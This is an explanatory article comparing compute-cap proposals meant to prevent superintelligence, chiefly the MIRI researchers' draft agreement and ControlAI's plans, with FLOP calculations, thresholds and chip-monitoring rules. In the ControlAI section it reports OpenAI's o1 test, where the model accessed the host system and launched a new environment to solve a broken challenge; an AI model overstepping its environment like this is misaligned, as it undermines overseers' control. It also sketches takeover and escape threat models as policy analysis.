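# Plans to prevent only superintelligence that cap AI training near or below today's largest models

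## What is a training-compute cap, and what counts as aiming only at superintelligence?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation, or "compute". Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers on which its behaviour depends. The European Union uses compute thresholds in its rules, as the United States did for a time, but only to decide which developers must report on their models or test them. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 would restrict the training itself: a draft international agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit; "A Narrow Path", by the campaign group ControlAI; and "Keep the Future Human", by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. All three are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human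 ability, by restricting training runs of a size that companies have already reached or nearly reached.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A small group of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a large group running for a week, and a cap treats the two alike.

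For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more.

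The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published the figures needed to try this on its model DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and only those 37 billion count in the calculation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An example in the European Commission's guidelines, reported by the trade news site PPC Land, fits the same rule. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22.

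Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they sustained. DeepSeek's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, a plausible rate for the chips it used. At the pace DeepSeek reported, 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 chips, the run passed 10^22 FLOP in about four hours and 10^24 on the seventeenth day of roughly 54.

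The rule of thumb covers the main training run but leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. The omission hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, but it matters much more for some later models.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the best public record of training sizes, which it estimates from whatever developers disclose. The table compares some of its estimates with two sets of rules.

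| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or rule at that level | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring threshold in the MIRI researchers' draft | 0.01 |
| 10^24 | Cap in the same draft; DeepSeek-V2 | 1 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the European Union's AI Act | 10 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 21 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 38 |
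| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 500 |

These numbers vary in reliability. Meta disclosed Llama 3.1's parameter count and number of training tokens, so its figure is fairly precise. OpenAI disclosed neither for GPT-4, so Epoch AI worked from the likely hardware and training time. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and a cost of $490 million, but warned that these estimates rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

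Grok 4 was the largest training run with a published compute estimate in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and no comparable estimate appears to be public for the closed models of 2026. The true maximum is probably higher by now. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one more year at that rate would raise the record above 2 × 10^27.

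### Caps, monitoring and licences

The effect of a FLOP figure depends on the rule attached to it. Suppose a law sets a figure of 10^24 FLOP, and a company wants to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run, which exceeded that amount. If the figure is a cap, the company may not do the run. If it is a licensing threshold, the company must apply for a licence, which the authority may refuse. If it is a monitoring threshold, the company may go ahead but must report the run, get it approved or let inspectors watch.

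The best-known compute threshold in force is used for monitoring. Under the European Union's AI Act, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it in *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider doesn't have to stop training, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 in a similar way until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

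*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The lower level is a monitoring threshold, but it comes close to a licensing requirement because the authorities can withhold approval.

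The middle projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator who only collects reports on models above that level would have more work, which raising the threshold would solve, whereas a cap at the same level would stop anyone from training those models.

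### Why the rules count compute

A government worried about dangerous AI cares about capability, meaning what a model can do. But developers can test a model only once it exists, and they cannot reliably predict what a larger one will be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues describe performance as rising with training compute "with occasional surprising leaps". Testing a finished model is good enough for a rule about who may sell it, but it comes too late for a rule meant to prevent the model from being built.

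A developer knows roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it begins, because it has to plan the chips, time and money. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that a company renting out the chips could potentially verify their use without seeing the developer's secrets. They consider compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before deployment.

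Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Outsiders already make rough estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. An inspector who knows where such a site is must still find out whether its chips are training new models or only running existing ones, so Scher and colleagues start their monitoring with that question.

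Pistillo and colleagues give another reason. They argue that because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a compute threshold can pick out potentially dangerous systems and leave universities and small companies alone. This is plainly true of a threshold at Grok 4's scale, but less so of one at 10^24. At the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour, that amount of its training compute cost about $1.6 million. A newcomer would pay more, since this figure excludes earlier research, but many organisations far from the frontier could still afford it.

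The main weakness of compute as a proxy is that a model's danger depends on its capabilities, and the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year as researchers find better training methods and data. This is called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their agreement took effect, models at the 10^24 cap would be more capable than models trained with that much compute today, "potentially much more".

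Even among models from roughly the same period, training compute and benchmark scores are only loosely linked. Epoch fitted curves relating the two for models whose compute it knew, leaving out one model each time and estimating its compute from its scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Errors of that size are tolerable when the models on the list span a factor of several hundred in compute, but awkward for a rule that permits 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and prohibits 1.1 × 10^24.

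The link between training compute and capability has weakened further in more recent models, because developers now gain capability after the main run, through heavier post-training and by letting a model compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller rivals.

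Both groups of researchers who defend compute thresholds therefore recommend only a modest role for them. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues would use one to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, and advise against using it to track a particular level of capability over time, since algorithmic progress makes that harder every year. A cap relies on the proxy more heavily than either of these uses. If a filter flags a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork, and a later test can correct the mistake. A cap would stop the same model from being trained, so no one could test whether it was harmless.

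### Superintelligence, and the difference between aim and reach

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A program that beats every living mathematician but cannot run a business or win an argument does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not qualify either, because in their usage it performs only at human level across all cognitive domains. A superintelligence would outperform people at every cognitive task, so it would also outmaneuver anyone who tried to switch it off.

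AGI and superintelligence are hard to separate in practice because the first may quickly lead to the second. AI research is a cognitive task, and if an AGI could do it, Scher and colleagues think a feedback loop could follow, in which AI systems build better AI systems and reach substantially superhuman ability within months or a few years. They consider AGI a serious risk in itself, but this loop is their main reason for stopping short of it. Although the draft's title mentions only superintelligence, the draft would halt progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research.

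To judge whether such a plan is still aimed only at superintelligence, it helps to separate a rule's aim, which is what it is meant to prevent, from its reach, which is what it forbids. Drink-driving laws aim to prevent crashes, but they forbid all driving above a set blood alcohol level, including many trips that would have ended safely. Lawyers call this surplus overbreadth, and some of it is unavoidable in a rule that a police officer can apply at the roadside.

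A fair way to identify a plan's aim is to ask whether its authors would still ban a class of training runs if they were certain those runs could never lead to superintelligence. Authors who also wanted to protect jobs, for example, would have a reason to keep the ban. By this test, Scher and colleagues have a narrow aim. They mention that a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, but mainly as a reason for other people to support it. Their own case rests chiefly on misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, and they would lift the halt once superintelligence could be developed safely. They also want to preserve access to existing AI applications, and they concede that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology. The halt would still cover a wide range of training, which their draft has to define in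 numbers. A declaration of aims can leave such numbers out, as the public statement of October 2025 did when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence without giving a compute figure.

The comparison with drink-driving fails on a point central to the dispute. Legislators could set the alcohol limit after studying a great many crashes, but nobody has ever observed a training run that produced a superintelligence, so there is no data showing how much compute is dangerous. No run so far has produced one, including Grok 4's, which has the largest published estimate at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and any larger runs that companies have not disclosed. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is above that estimate. The MIRI researchers' cap is five hundred times below it, and below the compute used to train GPT-4, which the public has been using since 2023. The MIRI researchers therefore have to explain why runs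 should be forbidden when larger ones have not produced a superintelligence.

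## What does the MIRI researchers' draft agreement ban, and why at 10^24 operations?

The MIRI researchers' case for the cap starts from the fact that nobody knows which training run would be the dangerous one. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids member countries to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), or to seek to do so, and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from trying. That ban alone would let a company train ever larger models and describe each one as an ordinary product. Article I therefore also forbids countries to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", citing "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI".

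The MIRI researchers justify this second duty in their commentary by arguing that a developer might create a superintelligence by accident while trying to build something more modest, and that it is unclear where the point of no return lies. A ban on the last step alone would work only if someone could recognise that step before taking it.

Most AI progress could count as an advance toward superintelligence, so the phrase needs limits before anyone can obey or enforce it. The other fourteen articles set those limits. They also establish a coalition led by the United States and China, with an agency of specialists, the Coalition Technical Body, to run the system day to day. Article II defines the terms, Article IV limits training, and Article V limits how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored facilities.

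### How a forbidden aim becomes a forbidden size

Article II replaces the authors' general definition of superintelligence with one based on the harm it could do. It defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system might meet this definition and still be worse than people at some things, such as writing poetry.

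No inspector could apply the definition, although the MIRI researchers call it operational. Only a catastrophe would show for certain that a system could destroy humanity, and before training there is no system to test. Asking companies about their intentions would not help much, since a company that wanted to build a superintelligence could deny it.

Article II avoids these problems with a legal presumption, a rule for assuming one fact once another is proven. If AI development breaks the limits in Article IV, and the Technical Body has not explicitly authorised it, the parties must assume that its aim is to create superintelligence. Under some countries' drug laws, courts similarly presume that a person carrying more than a set weight of a drug intends to sell it, though that person can usually try to prove otherwise.

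Under the presumption, Article I's ban on attempting to create superintelligence depends on a training run's size rather than its purpose. Suppose a hospital group uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model to read medical scans, without asking for authorisation. The run breaches Article IV whatever its purpose. It also breaches Article I, because the presumption treats it as an attempt to create superintelligence.

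That second label matters because Article XII allows countries to take "Protective Actions" when they have credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. These can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, in extreme cases, military strikes on AI hardware. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the coalition's governing council reviews it. A separate dispute process gives an accused country five days to explain itself. A strike on the hospital group's data centre would be unlikely, but the presumption clause makes no exception for a developer who can show a harmless purpose, so the safe course is to get authorisation before training starts.

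The presumption may also apply well below the cap. Article IV requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so an unapproved run of that size arguably breaks its "limits" too. At the price and pace DeepSeek reported for its training, 10^22 FLOP costs about $16,000. The draft's wording leaves unclear whether an unapproved run this cheap would count as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

### What the draft counts as training, and who must approve it

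In addition to the 10^24 FLOP cap, Article IV bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training here means any run after a model's initial training, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. The lower cap is mainly meant to prevent large modifications of those existing models, which people could keep using under the agreement.

The draft agreement defines a "training run" as any process that adjusts an AI's parameters by searching or learning. This covers a language model's initial training, as well as fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a particular job) and reinforcement learning (improving a model through rewards). The definition of AI includes any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and say that it should not apply to obviously safe systems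 such as spellcheckers. The caps apply to far more than chatbots, although the Technical Body could grant exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft also closes a loophole in how operations are counted. AI chips can work with less precise numbers, which take up fewer bits, and most can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer might therefore argue that two 8-bit operations should count as one. Article II rules this out by counting either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

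The definitions also don't specify whether the compute from successive training runs on the same model is added together. If each run counts separately, a developer could train a model in many instalments, each just under 10^22 FLOP, without needing approval for any of them. The final text would have to set a rule for how inspectors count these runs.

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, training is legal but closely supervised. Before a run starts, the host country must send the Technical Body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then visit the site and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. An American university would therefore need a Chinese inspector's consent to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*,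 an abridged account of the draft from May 2026, adds that the Technical Body could pause an approved run if it found something alarming.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval. The draft sets the threshold there so that hobbyists don't cross it by accident, and because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Supervising runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP helps catch cheating, and it also lets the Technical Body test the resulting models. From those tests, it could learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces and adjust the caps.

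### Why the limit on hidden chips is sixteen

To prevent people from secretly exceeding the cap on training, Article V requires countries to place every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, in a facility that they have declared to the Technical Body and opened to monitoring. Countries would have 120 days to do this. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

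Scher and colleagues chose the number sixteen to fit the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak. The authors assume that a trainer would get half of that, about 990 trillion, which gives:

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

Dividing each training limit by this speed gives the time that the largest permitted hidden cluster would need to reach that limit. The authors give the results for 10^22 and 10^24, and the figure for 10^23 comes from the same calculation. They call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, meaning that most trainers would be slower. The table's last column repeats the calculation with the 340 trillion operations per second that DeepSeek achieved on each chip.

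| Limit (FLOP) | What the draft requires above it | Time on 16 H100s, authors' assumptions | Time at DeepSeek's speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 3 weeks |
| 10^23 | No post-training | 73 days | 7 months |
| 10^24 | No training of any kind | 2 years | Nearly 6 years |

Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could easily carry out a run that should have had approval. Reaching the 10^24 cap would take so long that the authors call it "somewhat impractical". So the chip limit helps enforce that cap fairly well, but it is much less effective for the post-training cap, which the same cluster could reach in ten weeks.

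The calculation also assumes that small clusters stay separate. Twenty clusters of sixteen chips, working together without loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work together on one task. It also limits a cluster's total memory, to make it harder to spread a large run over many small sites. These rules help only if inspectors can find the clusters. The authors think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

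Caution about superintelligence is a reason to set the cap low, but the difficulty of finding hidden chips limits how low it can practically go. To keep the same two-year delay with a cap of 10^23 FLOP, countries would have to track down every cluster larger than one or two H100s. The researchers say they chose a threshold of sixteen H100s partly because lower limits become increasingly hard to enforce. A cap of 10^26 FLOP with the same delay would let inspectors ignore any cluster smaller than 1,600 H100s.

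### The reasons for 10^24

Scher and colleagues argue for a conservative cap mainly because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and a cap that is too high would do more harm than one that is too low. The coalition can raise a low cap after the world has gone without some useful models for a while, but if the cap is too high, someone may train a system that causes human extinction, which nobody could correct afterwards.

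The researchers also use the performance of existing models as a guide to how much compute appears safe. In 2025, people were already using systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The researchers expect models trained at the cap to be harmless, at least with the training methods of mid-2025.

Those methods will improve, so the MIRI researchers also want the cap to include a safety margin. Progress would continue while the agreement was being negotiated. The agreement would also ban much of the research that drives this progress, but the researchers don't expect the ban to stop it completely.

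All three arguments favour caution, but someone could accept them all and still propose a cap of 3 × 10^23 or 10^25 instead of 10^24. The argument from experience with existing models is especially flexible, because the cap it supports depends on which model is taken as the reference. A cap of 10^24 is about a third of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, while even a cap of 10^25 would be a fiftieth of the estimated 5 × 10^26 used for Grok 4. The MIRI researchers do not explain why they take the smaller model as their reference.

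The MIRI researchers don't claim much precision. They say that many of the draft's numbers are their best guesses and "should still be treated only as guesses", which would need further study before anyone signed. They put numbers in the main text only to make the proposal more concrete, and a real agreement might leave such details to technical annexes. This is a fair defence against the complaint that 10^24 is arbitrary. It also means that the rest of the draft could still work with a different number, if the chip limit changed to match.

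### How far the cap lies below the largest models

The commentary on Article IV describes 10^24 FLOP as "slightly below" the amount used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 times the cap. Elsewhere the authors mention DeepSeek-R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, at about four times the cap, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at about five times. The description is reasonable for these three models.

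It does not hold for Grok 4, whose training used about 500 times the cap, or even for GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training grows fivefold each year. At that rate, growth by a factor of 3.3 takes about nine months, and growth by a factor of 500 takes nearly four years.

According to the draft, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI reports in a footnote to its summary that about 30 had been trained with more than 10^25.

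The phrase is easier to defend if "near the state of the art" refers to what models could do. DeepSeek's models came close to the best of their day with far less compute than the largest runs. A developer using DeepSeek's methods at the cap would get a model somewhat weaker than DeepSeek-V3, and perhaps not very far behind the leaders of 2025. But the cap limits compute, so a company planning runs of 10^26 FLOP would have to make them a hundred times smaller, a much steeper reduction than the near-freeze that "slightly below" suggests.

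The wording is also out of date. The conference version of the paper, which Scher and colleagues published in July 2026, still describes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as "near-frontier AI models of today", although DeepSeek-R1 was by then about eighteen months old and gpt-oss-120B almost a year old. This version keeps the cap at 10^24 FLOP for the same reasons.

### Who can change the number, and when the ban would end

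The draft's thresholds are adjustable. The Technical Body would test models trained within the limits and propose changes if the results called for them. An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body. Each member could veto the Technical Body's decisions, so either country could block a change to the cap.

If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can change the training thresholds or the chip limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This emergency procedure would mostly be used to tighten the rules, since it is hard to see how a delay in raising the cap could endanger anyone's security. The MIRI researchers welcome the difficulty of loosening the rules and say the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure.

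*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same three training thresholds and limit of sixteen H100s. According to a footnote, apparently about the chip limit, this is twice the level that the book calls clearly safe, though probably still safe for some time.

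The website version puts a new international agency in charge, under a council made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority of those voting could change the training cap, even if the United States or China opposed it. A developer seeking approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead if the agency did not reply within thirty days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. The November 2025 draft keeps the same compute thresholds but gives control over the cap to the American and Chinese governments. It requires written consent from both countries' inspectors for runs in that range, and it adds the list of permitted techniques.

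Other countries would have little influence over the cap in the later version. They could recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject, and attend a review conference every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so that it could not train above the thresholds after leaving. It could still face Protective Actions if other countries found credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence.

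The agreement has no end date, and the authors think the halt might have to last decades. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. They want misalignment solved before the halt ends, and they don't know how long that will take. They also prefer a long agreement because leaders could shorten it if the work went well.

Scher and colleagues suggest the same conditions for lifting the restrictions in the November draft and the conference version. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Strong controls should exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Any later development should take place in a cautious project under global monitoring. They leave the details open to debate.

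They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power before lifting the halt. If governments kept the ban in place until they had solved these problems, its aim would no longer be only to prevent an unsafe superintelligence.

The agreement's articles set no conditions for ending the ban. The authors' discussion does, but meeting those conditions would not lift the cap automatically. The Executive Council would have to decide to lift it, and either the United States or China could block that decision even if the other had concluded that superintelligence was safe to build.

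## What does ControlAI's twenty-year plan restrict?

ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" (October 2024) proposes measures to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years, whereas the MIRI researchers' halt has no end date. The plan would ban certain kinds of AI and require licences for training runs above a set size. A year earlier, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had proposed a simpler and stricter treaty that would have forbidden even using models as large as GPT-4.

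ControlAI also describes superintelligence more broadly than the MIRI researchers do. Miotti calls it AI that is "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". A system could meet that description without outperforming people at every task or by a large margin.

### Why twenty years

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up regulators to prevent the development of superintelligence within their borders. In Phase 1, "Stability", they build international institutions, including an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that rivalry between countries doesn't undermine those rules. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence well enough to build powerful AI that people can control.

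Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function" in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview from the month the plan appeared. Anyone judging a set of measures has to check whether they would together hold for 20 years, and can't settle for a feeling that each one would help a little.

He also roughly estimated that governments and scientists might build the institutions and the basic science in less than 20 years. But projects like these usually overrun, and he thinks missing this deadline could mean extinction. He expects superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody acts, so a 20-year halt would be longer than that whole range.

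These reasons support a period of roughly 20 years, though Miotti said he knew people who thought that was too short. He also agreed with his interviewer that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it, however long that takes, so the restrictions aren't meant to expire after 20 years.

The long period makes it harder to rely on compute, because a threshold chosen in 2024 would have to work until 2044 despite algorithmic progress. Miotti called compute "a very good proxy" but said that policy shouldn't rely on it alone, citing OpenAI's o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer on each question. ControlAI therefore added rules that don't depend on compute.

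### The four conditions

ControlAI wrote its Phase 0 policies to meet four conditions:

- No AI improves other AIs.
- No AI can break out of the environment it runs in.
- No AI is "unbounded", meaning that its developer cannot say in advance what it will and won't be able to do.
- No AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

Only the last of these describes superintelligence itself. The others forbid things that ControlAI considers likely to lead to superintelligence or undermine the rules against it. Miotti argues that an AI able to improve itself or leave its environment could get around every other safeguard, including a limit on compute.

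Miotti's example of a breakout comes from OpenAI's own testing of o1. The testers gave the model a computer security challenge that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the system hosting the challenge, started a new environment there and solved the challenge inside it. It crossed one of the boundaries around it but never left the server. Under Miotti's rule, a developer who found such an ability would have to remove or contain it, or withdraw the model if that was impossible.

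The ban on unbounded AI could restrict more than any FLOP limit. A program that only scans images for cancer meets the condition easily, as does AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. For a general-purpose model, Miotti would ask for proof only that it lacks dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry. He thinks such proof is possible in principle for general systems, but said nobody had yet managed it.

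Miotti prefers to let developers find their own ways to meet this condition, so much of the plan's reach depends on how much proof a future regulator demands. Regulators who applied the condition strictly would have to block the general chatbots of 2024, even small ones, but they would block very few if they accepted a round of ordinary safety tests as proof.

### The dispute over "found systems"

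ControlAI also had to narrow its condition that no AI improves other AIs, because programs routinely improve other programs. The ban covers only "found systems" that improve other found systems. This is ControlAI's new term for systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. Language models are found systems because training sets their parameters.

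Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the clearest violation would be using GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, or use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code. They could also use AI to design chips or to transcribe a meeting of AI developers. His interviewer raised a harder case, in which an OpenAI researcher uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti described such help as a matter of degree and would leave borderline cases to the courts.

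An early critic of the plan argued that this condition wasn't worth including because it would add little protection against most dangers and would be too unpopular to pass unless legislators weakened it until it was useless. ControlAI replied that the "found systems" definition made the condition much less burdensome because it exempted most harmless software. The critic answered that the rule was still fairly onerous because nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems.

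The critic is right about the definition, which covers every modern language model and most image recognition and translation software. But ControlAI's condition restricts what AI developers do with found systems, rather than banning the systems themselves. A hospital could still use one to read scans, and an office could use one to write letters. The restriction could seriously hamper developers, though. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their engineers' work. Developers also commonly use one trained model to score another's answers during reinforcement learning, which the ban would forbid if read literally.

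### Miotti's 2023 treaty

ControlAI's plan uses compute in its remaining condition, the limit on general intelligence. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had relied on compute much more heavily. Under his draft treaty, countries would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between that level and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security.

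The cap is the same as in the MIRI researchers' later draft, but Miotti's treaty would affect existing models far more. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, after training it with about 21 times the permitted compute. Because the treaty forbids possession and use as well as training, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. The MIRI researchers would let people keep using the models they already have. Miotti's lower threshold, about $1,600 of training at DeepSeek's prices, is a tenth of theirs.

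Miotti gives few reasons for either number and does not derive them from a particular model or danger. He describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and calls both thresholds imperfect. He expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so member countries would review the thresholds every year, and he thinks they would have to lower them. A future international agency could adjust both numbers, and could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

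The treaty also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, although developers do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and it has no rule for converting between them. A developer could argue that most of a run's operations didn't count. The MIRI researchers closed this loophole in their draft.

Miotti's treaty targets more than superintelligence. It separately bans human-level AI and any other "highly dangerous" system, and its preamble covers misuse by people as well as loss of control. Preventing superintelligence alone would not require banning a model because it could help terrorists. ControlAI presents "A Narrow Path", by contrast, as a response only to superintelligence.

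*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global compute cap and a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be exempt from it. A critic objected that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory is as likely as a company to lose control of it. The draft treaty doesn't mention the consortium, though the treaty's agency would research highly powerful AI.

"A Narrow Path" returns to the idea of a special laboratory. In Phase 1, a joint laboratory called GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies could, under the kind of security that governments use for military secrets. Countries in the agreement would share the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe. Miotti favors this largely for political reasons, because countries that can share in a joint project are less tempted to race ahead alone and have a reason to stay in the agreement. This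 doesn't answer the critic's worry about an accident inside the laboratory. ControlAI's main answer is that GUARD would stop short of superintelligence, which assumes that its researchers could tell when they were getting close.

### From a cap to a licence

In "A Narrow Path", ControlAI uses compute thresholds mainly to decide who needs a licence. It gives figures in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for British lawmakers from early 2025. ControlAI asks the government to turn its AI Security Institute, which advises on AI risks, into a regulator with the power to issue three kinds of licence:

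- A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. The application would have to include a plan for reducing risks and for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.
- A cloud provider or data centre with more than 10^17 FLOP per second of computing power would need a compute licence. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.
- A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

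None of these is a compute cap. A licensed developer could train a model of any size, provided it broke none of the separate bans on dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals including Miotti's, similarly recommends strict oversight above a compute threshold.

| Proposal | Threshold | Rule above it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
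| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^21 FLOP | Safeguards required | International agency |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Development, possession and use banned | International agency |
| ControlAI, 2025 brief | 10^25 FLOP | Training licence required | National AI Security Board |
| ControlAI, 2025 brief | 10^17 FLOP per second | Compute licence required | National AI Security Board |

The training threshold is the same as the European Union's, but developers would need permission to cross it. The largest models had already crossed it when "A Narrow Path" appeared. GPT-4 used about twice the threshold amount of compute, and Llama 3.1-405B used nearly four times that amount. Grok 4 later used about fifty times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of it and would not have needed a training licence.

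The two main thresholds in the brief fit together fairly well. A data centre just small enough to avoid the compute licence could reach the training threshold only after:

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

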